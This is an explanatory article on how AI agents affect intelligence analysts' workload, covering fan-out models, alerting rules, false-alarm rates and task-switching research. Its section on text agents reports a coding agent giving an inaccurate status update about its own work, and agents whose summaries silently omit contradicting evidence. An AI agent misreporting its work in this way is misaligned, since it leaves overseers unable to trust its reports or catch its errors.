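# Human-machine teaming in intelligence analysis: workload, task switching and communication protocols for AI agents

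## How AI agents change the intelligence analyst's work

Intelligence analysis turns collected information into judgements that help someone make a decision. The information may come from satellite photographs, intercepted messages, human sources or the open press, and the decision-maker may be a minister, a military planner or a police chief. Martin's *AI and expertise*, an article for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes this as delegation, because policymakers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations and so rely on an intelligence service to gather information and on its analysts to make sense of it.

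In human-machine teaming, people and AI systems share a job such as intelligence analysis and depend on each other's output. Older software ran only when somebody used it, as when an analyst typed a search. An AI agent pursues a task over many steps and can send information or requests to people and other agents unprompted. An analyst with six agents at work may therefore get a message at any moment.

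Agents may save an analyst hours of searching, but they also take up attention, interrupt other work and need checking. One person can keep up with only a limited number of them. Psychologists and engineers have studied these effects for decades, mostly in pilots, drone operators and office workers, and very little in analysts.

### An analyst's day

The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019), a research agenda that a committee of scientists wrote for the US intelligence agencies, sorts the analyst's job into five activities. The first is keeping their own list of open questions. For an analyst who follows one country's missile programme, the list might include whether the programme is moving from testing to production and who supplies the guidance systems. The list changes when colleagues, policymakers or events turn up something new.

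The analyst spends much of the morning on the second activity, keeping up with incoming reporting. The analyst has set up searches over several databases, filters the results by a personal method, reads what is left and discusses it with whoever is around. Today a satellite image shows a new building at a known factory.

The analyst then weighs possible explanations by checking each against earlier reporting. The building could be a production line, a repair hall or a decoy put up for satellites to see. The analyst never has time to ask every question about a piece of evidence, and so asks only a few.

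The fourth activity is sharing the analysis with others. Sometimes a word to a colleague is enough. A formal report takes longer because the analyst has to lay out the sources so readers can follow the argument, coordinate the text with other specialists, and revise and defend it when they object. Much of this stage is waiting. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argued in a 2026 opinion piece that an analyst may now receive machine-generated correlations in seconds but still wait hours or days for coordination between agencies, source validation or approval. The last activity is building expertise, which the committee lists as something to do "when time permits".

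### The ecosystem in the 2019 survey

The committee called a possible future workplace a "human–machine ecosystem". It described what such a system might look like so that it could work out what research the agencies would need first, but it did not offer a plan for building one.

The ecosystem has four kinds of parts: analysts, semiautonomous agents, tools and sensors. The agents choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal and learn from feedback. The committee included "semi" to stress that people would stay involved in critical decisions. Tools provide a predictable service, such as processing a set of images. Sensors monitor the surroundings and the analysts themselves, for instance for signs of fatigue. The committee hoped that agents would monitor more data than any team of people could read, search across networks with restricted access, find connections between one analyst's problem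 and another's, and take over tasks when a person had too much to do.

A comparison of old and new work in the survey makes this more concrete. Three of its rows, shortened:

| Activity | The analyst's work today | The same work in the ecosystem |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping up with information | The analyst sets up searches, filters the results and reads the selection | The system learns from the analyst's searches and presents items unasked; the analyst rates them; the system alerts two analysts when their searches connect |
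| Analysing it | The analyst looks for patterns and considers a few of the possible questions | Analyst and system form hypotheses together; the analyst rates them; the system looks for evidence for and against the top-rated ones and can gather other analysts' feedback at the same time |
| Communicating | The analyst writes, sources, coordinates and defends the report | The system passes insights to analysts on related issues; the analyst selects a working hypothesis; the system prepares a draft for review |

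The analyst used to start every step of the process in the first row. The survey's full version of the new process has six steps, and the system starts three of them: it presents items, alerts the two analysts, and assembles a graphical display. In two of the other three, the analyst rates what the system has just produced. The analyst therefore searches less and instead answers a series of small requests for judgement.

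If the system can gather feedback on a hypothesis from several analysts at once, as in the second row, one analyst's work can interrupt the others. When an analyst enters a hypothesis, three colleagues could receive a request for comment a few minutes later, while each is in the middle of another task.

### Messages on the agents' schedule

The committee expected many agents to work side by side and to deliver new information asynchronously, meaning when the sender has it rather than when the recipient is ready for it. A large network of agents could push notifications to analysts at random and sometimes short intervals. Because the committee counted people as agents too, its warning that agents might interrupt one another's tasks also covers machines interrupting people, people interrupting machines, and people interrupting each other through a machine.

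Workload is the share of a person's limited time and attention that their current tasks require. It can be high because of one hard task or twenty easy ones that arrive close together. Task switching is moving attention from one task to another, by choice or because of an interruption. An analyst who stops studying a new building to read an alert about a shipment switches once, then again on returning to the building. Each switch takes time, even when the alert is useful.

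The committee could not say how much time interruptions take or how much they damage the analysis. The research it reviewed had mixed findings. People sometimes make up for an interruption by working harder afterwards, which may add to their stress. In a task with many steps, they may have to go back several steps to recover their place. Some studies found that multitasking improved efficiency. Most of the laboratory research on switching used rapid classifications, such as alternating judgements of colour and orientation, and the committee found little on how a task's difficulty or priority affects which task people choose. An analyst weighs both when deciding whether to leave a half-written paragraph to respond to an alert.

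As a first rule of thumb for sending information, the committee suggested that the system should send evidence of an unusually serious risk to the responsible analyst as fast as possible, and schedule lower-risk transfers so as not to strain the analyst. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle the harder problem of how to judge a finding's urgency before the analyst has seen it. In this design the agent usually makes that judgment, so an agent that overrates its findings could interrupt the analyst all day.

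The committee therefore asked for communication protocols, which are rules on who may send what to whom, when, in what form and with what priority. Software engineers also use the term more narrowly, for the technical standards by which agents exchange data. A protocol for the missile analyst might let a launch warning through at once, hold new shipping records until the analyst finishes a section of the draft, and require every alert to begin with the reason for sending it.

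Conclusion 7-2 of the survey lists seven research goals for human–machine teams in intelligence analysis. The last is to identify guidelines for communication protocols that let people and agents share information in ways that suit the analysts and limit the disadvantages of interruption and multitasking. A related goal is to study workload among networked people and agents with methods from neuroscience. Another concerns systems that track how analysts work, perhaps to find a good moment to interrupt. Such tracking raises privacy questions and may disturb the analysts' work habits.

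The committee also suggested using testbeds, realistic trial environments in which people and agents could work together before anyone relied on the result. It wanted the research to stay open and unclassified as far as possible. Outside researchers can rarely observe intelligence work because it is secret, but a virtual testbed would at least let several institutions study the same simulation of it.

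### Supervising instead of doing

When agents do the searching and drafting, the analyst's remaining work looks more like what engineers call supervisory control, which means setting goals for automated systems, watching them and stepping in when needed. The missile analyst tells an agent to search for guidance suppliers, checks now and then whether the search has gone off topic, and corrects it if so.

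An analyst working with AI agents needs situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Analysts gain some of this awareness by reading reports themselves. An analyst who instead reads an agent's summary of three hundred reports may know the conclusion but not that the agent left out the one report that contradicted it. The National Academies committee cited research from aviation and similar fields that links overreliance on automation to more failures and poorer awareness. It added that nobody had yet assessed whether the same holds in the more fluid setting of intelligence analysis. The committee also said that machines might help analysts recover their awareness of a task after a switch.

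Supervision also creates more handoffs, in which a task, with its context and responsibility, passes from one person or agent to another. The context tends to get lost, which was already a problem in intelligence work before AI agents. According to The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, the finished document leaves out the most important steps in an analyst's work: the alternative hypotheses, the biases weighed in each source, and the contingencies. The article proposes that AI tools record each step, so that the product becomes a searchable log of the analysis instead of a summary. A log would help whoever later has to find out why a judgement went wrong. It would help less during a handoff, because the recipient would have more to read in the same amount of time.

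Responsibility is harder to transfer than context. The committee asked who should be responsible when a team misses a threat because an agent failed, and who decides whether to audit, switch off or keep trusting an agent that has begun to give strange results. It left both questions open, but someone on the team has to keep them in mind, which adds work. The survey mentions the concern that new oversight and management tasks could compete with the analysis.

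### Agents that supply information and agents that request a decision

When assessing workload, it helps to distinguish an agent that supplies information ("a tanker near the port has switched off its transponder") from an agent that requests a decision ("may I drop this source from the search, since it contradicts the others?"). Most discussion of notifications treats all messages from agents alike.

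The items an agent sends can usually wait, so the analyst can read several together later while the agent keeps working. The workload comes from sorting useful items from useless ones. The committee gave the example of a system that lists two important connections among 100 spurious ones, and feared that analysts might ignore them all. An agent that sends only its best guesses avoids this problem but may hold back an important item that looks minor.

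Feedback does not solve this problem either. The committee asked whether an agent might become more permissive if an analyst marked everything as uninteresting, to raise its chances of including something useful. That response is reasonable from a search engineer's point of view, but it would increase the material the analyst was trying to reduce.

When an agent asks for a decision, it may sit idle until the analyst answers, or it may proceed on a default that the analyst never chose. To answer well, the analyst has to work out which sources the agent had, what it had already ruled out, and what approval would lead to. An analyst who approves the request also becomes responsible for the result. Analysts can always answer quickly by approving, which is a tempting way to reduce their workload under pressure.

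In a hypothetical case, ten agents that each send a message every half-hour produce twenty messages an hour, or one every three minutes on average. If eighteen of them supply information and take a minute each to read, and two request decisions that take ten minutes each to make properly, the analyst spends 38 minutes of every hour on messages, plus the time lost in switching between tasks. The two decision requests take up 20 of those 38 minutes, although they are only a tenth of the messages.

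Analysts can stop agents from sending them requests only by giving the agents more authority. The committee asked for what purposes an agent should be able to forward information to another party, delete information it judges worthless, or open a new line of analysis. Any of these actions that an agent may not take on its own becomes a request to the analyst. The committee noted that research on aircraft navigation and production facilities consistently supports keeping at least one person actively involved when a system reaches a decision or chooses an action. If that carries over to intelligence work, some of these requests are necessary for human control, and a protocol can make them easier to answer but should not try to eliminate them.

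An agent may also offer its view before, while or after the analyst forms one, and the committee expected different rules on timing to lead to different outcomes. An early view may save the analyst effort, whereas a late one comes after the work is done but gives the analyst something to check an independent judgement against.

### Where the agencies stand in late 2026

In a speech in April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced that the agency would put AI "coworkers" into the platforms its analysts use. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that these systems would help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards. They would also sort incoming material and flag trends for analysts to review. According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), they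 would be in all analytic platforms within two years. Ellis expected that within a decade officers would manage teams of AI agents and the CIA would treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner".

Ellis also said the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. The 2019 survey reported nearly 140, a figure from a 2017 talk by another CIA official, so the count roughly doubled in eight years. The count is a poor guide to which tools analysts use. The earlier projects included algorithms that tag objects in video, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which summarises reporting by Politico, describes the 300 as projects the agency tested, in areas such as data processing and translation. The total also doesn't show how many of them send analysts anything unprompted.

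The most striking item in the speech was the CIA's first AI-generated intelligence report. Defense One wrote only that the agency used AI to generate it, while Semafor wrote that no human was involved. The difference matters for workload because a draft that an analyst reviews, as in the survey's ecosystem, shifts effort from writing to checking, whereas a report with no human involvement takes no analyst's time unless someone questions it. Neither account gives the report's subject or explains how the agency checked it. According to The Decoder, Ellis stressed that people would continue to make the important decisions.

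Osiris is a generative AI platform that the CIA built. Collins (2026) reported in *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC* that all 18 US intelligence agencies use it. It summarises large amounts of open-source material, and analysts can question it through a chatbot. This is closer to the older pattern, in which the analyst asks and the machine answers, than to a team of agents with their own schedules.

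Intelligence agencies are also reorganising to adopt AI. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered them to buy AI faster and work more with commercial suppliers. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, planned a reorganisation with a mission centre for AI, to begin in October and reach full capacity in January 2027. The CIA overhauled its technology offices, partly to make better use of its data (*CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing*, SC Media, 2026). Its director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency could not wait for a "risk-free approach" (*CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, DiMolfetta, 2026).

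Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, has made comparable but more limited statements. In a lecture in May 2026, its director, Anne Keast-Butler, said that GCHQ was embedding frontier AI deeper in its operations to enhance algorithms, translate foreign languages and find "needles in haystacks" faster, according to LBC's *AI is ‘unstoppable force’ that the UK must harness for good*. The agents she discussed are part of a planned national cyber defence, which Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years* describes as a system to identify threats to services such as energy, water and healthcare. In her reported remarks, Keast-Butler did not forecast, as Ellis did, that officers would be in charge of teams of agents.

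The fullest account of human-machine teams from inside the CIA is *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025), written by a retired officer and two of the agency's strategists. It describes three phases. In the first, officers stop collecting and processing information by hand and start overseeing AI systems and verifying their output. In the second, AI becomes an active collaborator, and officers guide the development of hypotheses. In the third, people concentrate on oversight, strategy and final decisions. The authors express their own views, not the agency's, and acknowledge that the scheme relies on substantial advances in AI.

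Grunspan and colleagues would let AI systems manage the flow of information between teams in real time and deliver insights to those who need them most. They present speed of delivery as a benefit throughout. They do not discuss how much an immediate insight disrupts an officer who is busy with something else, or how the system would know who needs it most, although the 2019 committee wanted guidelines on both questions. The Cipher Brief comes closer to the problem when it warns that faster collection can overwhelm coordination and faster analysis can outpace dissemination. Its warning is about whole agencies, but a single analyst can fall behind in the same way.

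In these announcements, officials have given numbers of projects, dates and the names of new offices, but no measurements of workload. They have not reported how many messages an analyst receives from AI systems in a day, whether checking a machine's draft takes less time than writing one, or how often alerts interrupt other work. Ellis forecast that officers would manage teams of agents but gave no number for the size of a team. Such estimates exist for other supervisors, mainly people in charge of several robots or unmanned vehicles.

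## Models of how many agents one person can supervise and when a message should interrupt

Once robots could work for a while without help, engineers began to ask how many one person could supervise, since a supervisor can attend to one robot while the others work. Fan-out is the estimated maximum number of robots, or agents, that one person can supervise in this way. The basic formula needs only two measurements, so it is tempting to apply it to AI agents.

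### Fan-out

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines neglect time (NT) as how long, on average, a person can leave a robot alone before its performance falls below a chosen threshold. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to bring the performance back up, including the time taken to work out what the robot has been doing.

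As an illustration, suppose an agent searches shipping records for the missile analyst. It runs for 20 minutes before its searches drift off topic, and the analyst needs 4 minutes to read the results and redirect it. The analyst then has 20 free minutes, enough to give 4 minutes each to five more agents. When the fifth is back at work, the first needs help again. The analyst can therefore supervise those five plus the original one:

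FO = NT/IT + 1 = 20/4 + 1 = 6

The result depends on the threshold. An analyst with stricter standards might want to correct the same agent after 8 minutes, and the fan-out would then be 8/4 + 1 = 3. A claim that someone can supervise six agents therefore means little unless we know how good the agents' work has to be.

The formula also requires identical agents. For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues check each robot separately: can the person attend to all the others within its neglect time? Suppose an analyst has three agents:

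| Agent | Runs alone for | Then needs |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 60 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Drafting | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Searching | 10 minutes | 3 minutes |

Together the agents take up only about 63% of the analyst's time, but the monitoring and drafting agents can need 19 minutes between them, and the searching agent can work for only 10 minutes without help. The team therefore fails the test unless the analyst interrupts the review of the draft to help the searching agent, which adds another task switch.

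### Waiting and utilisation

Six identical agents from the first example would fill the analyst's whole day, because each cycle lasts 24 minutes and six interactions of 4 minutes take all 24. Utilisation, the share of working time a supervisor spends actively engaged in a task, would be 100%.

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse above 70% utilisation. In the example, 70% of a 24-minute cycle is 16.8 minutes, enough for about four agents. But analysts also have their own work, and if reading and writing take 40% of the day, two agents bring the total to 73%. Nobody has shown that the 70% ceiling applies to people who read and judge text, so it is best to treat it as a warning against planning for a full schedule.

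The original formula also leaves out waiting. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, list what has to be true for it to hold: requests for help arrive one at a time and get an immediate response, the operator is never idle while a vehicle needs attention, and the operator always turns to the right vehicle. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add wait time (WT):

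FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

They identify three sources of waiting. A vehicle waits during the interaction, while the operator works out the problem and decides what to do. It waits in a queue while the operator is busy with another vehicle. It also waits when the operator has lost situation awareness and has not noticed that it needs help. Interaction time already includes the first kind, so WT includes only the other two.

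With 4 minutes of waiting, the fan-out in this example drops from 6 to 20/(4 + 4) + 1 = 3.5, or three whole agents. In the paper's simulator test, waiting reduced the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, mostly because problems went unnoticed.

Queues form even when the analyst has enough time overall. Suppose the example agents' running and interaction times vary randomly, averaging 20 and 4 minutes. Under a standard queueing calculation with exponentially distributed times, requests then wait an average of 2.6 minutes with four agents, 5.7 minutes with six and 10.4 minutes with eight.

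The extended formula is somewhat circular because waiting time depends on the number of agents, which the formula is supposed to estimate. It gives a fan-out of about 4 using the wait for four agents and about 3 using the wait for six. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit on how many vehicles a person could control, not as a prediction of the actual number.

Neglect time can also depend on team size. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, compared four methods of estimating fan-out with how well people directed simulated robots. Performance peaked at four to six robots, and none of the methods predicted this consistently. People with only a few robots tended to micromanage them, which shortened the measured neglect times, so the original formula gave higher estimates when neglect times were measured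 with larger teams. The version that included wait time gave steadier estimates, but they were too low. A trial with two agents may therefore be a poor guide to whether an analyst can handle eight.

Task switching is another difficulty, because someone who turns from one vehicle to another has to rebuild a mental picture of the second one's situation. Cummings and Mitchell suspected that this rebuilding matters, but they could not separate it from the rest of the interaction, because mouse clicks show when an operator selects a vehicle and not when the operator understands its problem. It would be at least as hard to measure in an analyst reading an agent's summary.

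Nehme and Cummings also object that neither formula measures overall mission performance. Their alternative adds the cost of missed targets to the cost of operating the vehicles and looks for the range of team sizes with the lowest total. For analysts, the total would have to include the cost of errors that get into a finished report. Minimising this total seems a better aim than finding how many agents a person can keep busy, although someone would have to assign a cost to a wrong judgement.

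### Agents that write text

Danjou, in *the human is the new bottleneck*, applies fan-out to office agents. He notes that a stalled coding agent can wait, whereas a drone might crash, but argues that the ratio holds for any kind of agent. His arithmetic is right, but the ratio requires a neglect time, and a supervisor who reads text may not be able to tell when that time has run out.

A supervisor can see on a map that a drone has left its route, but an agent's summary that omits the one contradictory report looks like any other summary. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a coding agent that made two mistakes in one session. It first tried to open a file in the wrong place, which produced a visible failure. Later it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already inspected code that contained the step. That report looked like an ordinary status update,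 so a supervisor could catch the mistake only by checking the code.

Clark (2026), in *Should bosses be paid less for managing AI bots?*, complains that office agents fail silently where older software would crash or display an error message. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that keeping a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that person can independently see what is happening in it. An analyst who knows only what the agent reports does not meet this condition.

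For text agents, it therefore helps to separate the time until the agent stops or asks for help from the time until its work becomes unacceptable. Computer logs record the first, and in February 2026 Anthropic published such data for its coding agent, Claude Code. The median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds, according to the newsletter Latent Space, while Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* put the longest at more than forty minutes. Using these as neglect times, with 4 minutes of interaction, would give a fan-out of 1.2 at the median and 11 for a forty-minute stretch. Neither estimate would be reliable, because a short run may just reflect a small task, and an agent can work for forty minutes on a false premise.

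The analyst can find errors by checking, but that lengthens the interaction. If skimming a summary takes 4 minutes and opening its sources takes 10, fan-out in the example falls from 6 to 3. An agent's general accuracy is a poor guide to how much checking it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

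The robot models also assume that one robot's performance does not affect another's, which is a weak assumption for an analyst's agents because they may well use each other's output. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes contamination, in which an agent keeps and reuses a faulty result, and cascades, in which one error affects several later steps. If a search agent assigns a ship to the wrong owner, a drafting agent may build a paragraph on it, and a monitoring agent may start watching the wrong company. Redirecting the search agent takes 4 minutes, but the analyst still has to find out what other work the mistake affected.

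Recent estimates for AI agents are low. An adviser on the future of work told Clark that he runs no more than two or three agents at once. According to TecnoAndroid's *DeepSeek sperimenta un super agente AI che coordina altri agenti*, researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek put the limit for effective supervision at three to five. The example's result of 3.5 is close to these numbers, but its inputs were invented, so the match is not evidence for the formula. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), researchers still have to establish how many agents an expert can reliably oversee, and the number will probably vary with the goal and the field.

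The time a supervisor has to intervene may matter more than the number of agents they supervise. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reviews studies of remote supervision and finds that this time is consistently among the strongest predictors of how well people take over, often ahead of experience. An analyst might manage ten agents whose drafts are due next week but struggle with two that send warnings straight to a minister's office.

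### When a message should interrupt

Even an analyst with few agents needs some rule for when their messages may interrupt. The best-known one comes from Eric Horvitz and other researchers at Microsoft, who worked on email alerts in the late 1990s. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, compare the expected cost of leaving a message unread with the expected cost of disrupting the recipient. In a simplified form, the system should interrupt now if

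EC × D > ECA

EC, the expected criticality, is the average loss for each minute the message goes unread. D is the expected number of minutes until the recipient would see it without an alert. ECA is the expected cost of alerting the recipient now.

The system has to estimate all three. For EC, it multiplies the probability that a message belongs to each urgency class by that class's loss per minute, then adds the results. It calculates ECA the same way, using the probability of each of the recipient's possible states of attention, such as writing, browsing or sitting in a meeting, and the cost of an interruption in that state.

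In this example, one point is the value of one minute of the analyst's time. Each minute of delay loses 20 points for a critical message and 0.1 for an ordinary one. An interruption loses 15 points if the analyst is concentrating on a draft, which has a 60% chance, and 2 points if the analyst is doing light reading, which has a 40% chance. The expected loss from interrupting is therefore 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 2 = 9.8 points. Without an interruption, the analyst will probably look at new messages in 40 minutes.

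| | Possible launch preparations | New shipping records |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the message is critical | 30% | 0.1% |
| Expected loss per minute | 6.07 points | 0.12 points |
| Expected loss over 40 minutes | 243 points | 4.8 points |
| Cost of interrupting | 9.8 points | 9.8 points |
| Decision | Interrupt | Hold |

The system may be able to deliver the shipping records before the full 40 minutes have passed. Suppose the analyst finishes a section after 10 minutes, and the penalty for interrupting at this breakpoint is only 2 points. The penalty for waiting the remaining 30 minutes is 3.6 points, so the system should send the records at the breakpoint.

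Grouping messages can also change whether an interruption is justified. Horvitz and colleagues add up the benefits of several messages and subtract a penalty for the single, more complicated alert. If five sets of shipping records are worth 24 points together and the penalty for one alert about all five is 14 points, the alert is worth sending, even though none of the five would justify an interruption alone. The researchers warn that this sum can overstate the benefit when the messages concern the same subject.

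The rule also discounts information that people would soon find for themselves. *Decision theoretic principles and policies for notification*, a Microsoft patent (Horvitz, Hovel and Kadie, 2003), subtracts the expected value of the user learning the information independently. An alert about a report that the analyst is about to open has almost no value, however important the report is.

Microsoft built working systems on these principles. *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication* describes Priorities, which ranked email by the expected cost of delayed review and sent the most urgent messages to the user's phone. The researchers' models used calendars, deadlines, the software in use, keyboard and mouse activity, and sound in the office to estimate whether someone was busy. It would be hard to get an intelligence agency to approve a microphone that detects conversation.

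The weakest part of the formula for intelligence work is the estimate of criticality. If the agent gives the shipping records in the illustration a 1% chance of being critical instead of 0.1%, the expected loss over 40 minutes rises from 4.8 to 12 points, and the system interrupts the draft. Few people could say with confidence which probability is right. The formula usefully makes the disagreement explicit but cannot resolve it. A constant loss per minute is also a simplification, because a warning may be very valuable until a convoy leaves and almost worthless an hour later.

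When an agent asks for a decision, the benefit of interrupting is the expected improvement in what the agent does next. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats this as a value-of-information problem, in which asking reduces the agent's uncertainty before it acts but interrupts the person and delays the work. The benefit also depends on when the agent asks. An agent unsure which of two companies to investigate can avoid an entire wasted search by asking before it starts, but asking afterward may save nothing.

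The basic rule also judges each alert separately. Ten agents could each send a message that passes the test, and together the messages could make it impossible for the person to work. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this problem for systems that pause an agent's risky actions until a person approves them. In its example, the system that requests more approvals has the worse outcome, because reviewing routine actions leaves the person with too little attention for the dangerous action. These results come from a model rather than from observations of tired people.

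One way to limit interruptions is to give an agent a budget for the user's attention. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) evaluates how well agents use such a budget over a whole task. The budget forces an agent to compare its questions with each other. If an analyst supervises several agents, though, the agents would have to share one budget, or the total would grow with every new agent.

### Base rates and false alarms

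When relevant items are rare, most alerts are wrong even if the detector is good. The National Academies committee made this point about AI for intelligence analysis without working through the numbers. Suppose an agent screens 1,000 items a day, of which 2 are relevant. It detects 95% of the relevant items and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others:

- Correct alerts: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9
- False alarms: 998 × 0.05 = 49.9
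- Total: about 52 alerts a day

Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 1.9/51.8, or just under 4%. Checking the alerts at 4 minutes each takes almost three and a half hours, or 43% of an eight-hour day. The time left under the 70% ceiling is enough for one of the agents in the fan-out example and very little else.

A developer could truthfully say this system catches 95% of relevant items with a false-alarm rate of only 5%, but about 26 of every 27 alerts the analyst receives are false. For half the alerts to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.2%.

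The analyst can raise the threshold so that the agent alerts only when it is more confident. Suppose it then detects 80% of relevant items and raises false alarms on 1% of the rest:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a day | 52 | 12 |
| Share that are correct | 4% | 14% |
| Checking time a day | 3 hours 27 minutes | 46 minutes |
| Relevant items missed in 100 days | 10 | 40 |

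Each day, the higher threshold saves the analyst 161 minutes but misses 0.3 more relevant items. The lower threshold therefore requires about nine more hours of checking per additional relevant item found. That could be well worth the time for signs of an attack but far too long for a minor change in a company's ownership, so a single threshold for all subjects is unlikely to suit both.

These figures also overstate the benefit of the lower threshold, because they assume that the analyst recognises every correct alert, and people tend to overlook rare targets. When a team raises the threshold, it sees the analyst's queue shorten the same day, but nobody sees the extra misses until something happens. An overloaded team may therefore keep raising the threshold without realising how many more targets it is missing.

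A second agent could screen the alerts before they reach the analyst. If it had the same detection and false-alarm rates as the first agent, and their errors were independent, 4.3 alerts a day would remain, and 42% of them would be correct. The errors are probably not independent if both agents run on the same language model, because an item that misleads one may well mislead the other. The second agent would also discard some correct alerts, reducing total detection from 95% to about 90%.

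### Which task an overloaded analyst chooses

When an analyst finishes a task, several alerts and requests may still be waiting. The fan-out formulas don't cover how people choose among them, and people don't necessarily choose the most important one. *Discrete task switching in overload* (Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria, 2015) presents a model of this choice, Strategic Task Overload Management (STOM), built from a meta-analysis of 31 experiments.

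The model describes a person who can do only one task at a time while others wait. At each step, the person either stays with the current task or switches to a waiting one. The properties of the current task affect how strongly the person tends to stay with it, and the properties of the waiting tasks affect how attractive they are. The model uses both to calculate the probabilities of staying and switching.

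People are somewhat reluctant to switch tasks. Across 25 estimates, they stayed with the current task about 60% of the time (confidence interval 58% to 62%). Many of the experiments asked participants to do two tasks equally often and in random order, so someone without a preference would have stayed about half the time.

Four properties make a waiting task more attractive:

- **Low difficulty.** In eleven experiments, people chose the easier of two tasks 63% of the time.
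- **Interest.** In a study of people choosing between search databases, they preferred the more interesting ones to the easier ones.
- **Priority.** People favour important tasks, but the effect may be small when several compete.
- **Salience.** A task with a noticeable reminder attracts more attention, and sounds work better than visual signals.

The evidence is strongest for difficulty. For the other three properties, Wickens and colleagues could establish the direction of the effect but could not reliably estimate its size. They also report experiments with four competing tasks in which people favoured an easy, salient task over one they rated as more interesting and more important.

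Suppose the missile analyst has two requests waiting. One agent has sent a chime and an "approve" button for a routine search. Another has left a note in its log that two sources on the new building contradict each other. The contradiction matters more, but under the model the analyst would be more likely to turn to the search first, because it is easier and came with a chime. An analyst who clears twenty easy approvals can feel productive while the contradiction goes unaddressed all afternoon.

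The opposite failure is to stay with one task for too long. Wickens and colleagues mention an airliner that crashed in the Everglades after its crew became so absorbed by a possible landing-gear fault that they stopped monitoring their altitude. The 2015 model includes no effect of the current task's difficulty on whether people leave it, for lack of evidence. *Time Sharing Between Robotics and Process Control* (Wickens, Gutzwiller and colleagues, 2016) reports a later test that starts from the premise that people are less likely to leave a difficult task once they are doing it. Analysts may therefore put off a hard review and then, once they have started it, neglect their other tasks.

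The 60% figure does not translate directly to an analyst's day, because most of the underlying experiments involved choices on a timescale of a second or less. If someone has a 60% chance of staying on a task at each choice, and the choices are independent, the chance of still being on it after three choices is about 22%. Those three choices could take three seconds or half an hour, depending on how often people reconsider what they are doing. Many of the experiments also did not truly overload their participants. Wickens and Gutzwiller (2017), in *The Status of the Strategic Task Overload Model (STOM)*, report growing support for the model as well as uncertainties that need further work.

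The direction of the effects is still reason to worry about silent errors. An agent that doesn't detect its own mistake sends no alert, and its work is often the hardest to check, so an analyst who chooses tasks as the model predicts will get to that agent last.

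## Laboratory experiments on interruption and task switching

The alerting rule requires an estimate of the work lost to each interruption, and the worked example used an assumed loss of 15 minutes' work for an analyst concentrating on a draft. Psychologists have tried to measure this loss in controlled experiments. Their participants are mostly students and their tasks last from a second to a few minutes, so the results are more useful for explaining what goes wrong than for replacing the 15-minute figure.

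### Switching between simple tasks

In a typical switching experiment, participants see a series of digits and judge either each digit's parity (odd or even) or its value (high or low). The task may stay the same from one digit to the next or change. The switch cost is the extra time or errors that follow a change. In many versions, a cue indicates the task before the digit appears, so researchers can vary how much warning people get.

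Monsell's review of this research, *Task switching* (2003), reports that people respond substantially more slowly just after switching tasks and usually make more errors. Time to prepare reduces this effect, and practice tends to reduce it too, but neither removes it. Some of it remains even when people have ten seconds to prepare.

Monsell attributes the switch cost partly to the time people need to reconfigure their minds for the new task and partly to lingering interference from the old one. Psychologists have long argued about how much each contributes. Arrington and Logan (2004) explain that if the interference fades passively, the delay does not measure how long any active mental process takes. *What are we measuring when we measure task switch costs?* (2024) took up the same problem. The problem matters in practice because a warning gives people time to reconfigure but may do little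 to reduce interference from the old task.

In most of these experiments, researchers tell participants when to switch. In *The Cost of a Voluntary Task Switch*, Arrington and Logan let participants choose between the two digit tasks, asking only that they do both equally often and in random order. Switching still slowed them by 310 milliseconds when the next digit came after 0.1 seconds and by 94 milliseconds when it came after one second. Participants also repeated tasks more often than a random order would produce, a reluctance to switch that Wickens and colleagues built into their model of overload.

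People may avoid switching tasks partly because they dislike it. *The subjective evaluation of task switch cues*, a preregistered study, links people's negative feelings about switching to how often they choose to do it. But in another experiment, almost all participants switched tasks even though they could have avoided it, and switching slowed them down.

These delays add up to little over an analyst's working day. The analyst with ten agents in the earlier example received twenty messages an hour, or 160 in an eight-hour day. If each message causes a switch away and a switch back, at 310 milliseconds per switch, the delays total about 1 minute and 40 seconds a day. But someone judging digits has nothing to remember from before the switch, whereas an analyst who returns to a half-finished comparison of two satellite images has to work out where they left off.

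### How people recover a suspended task

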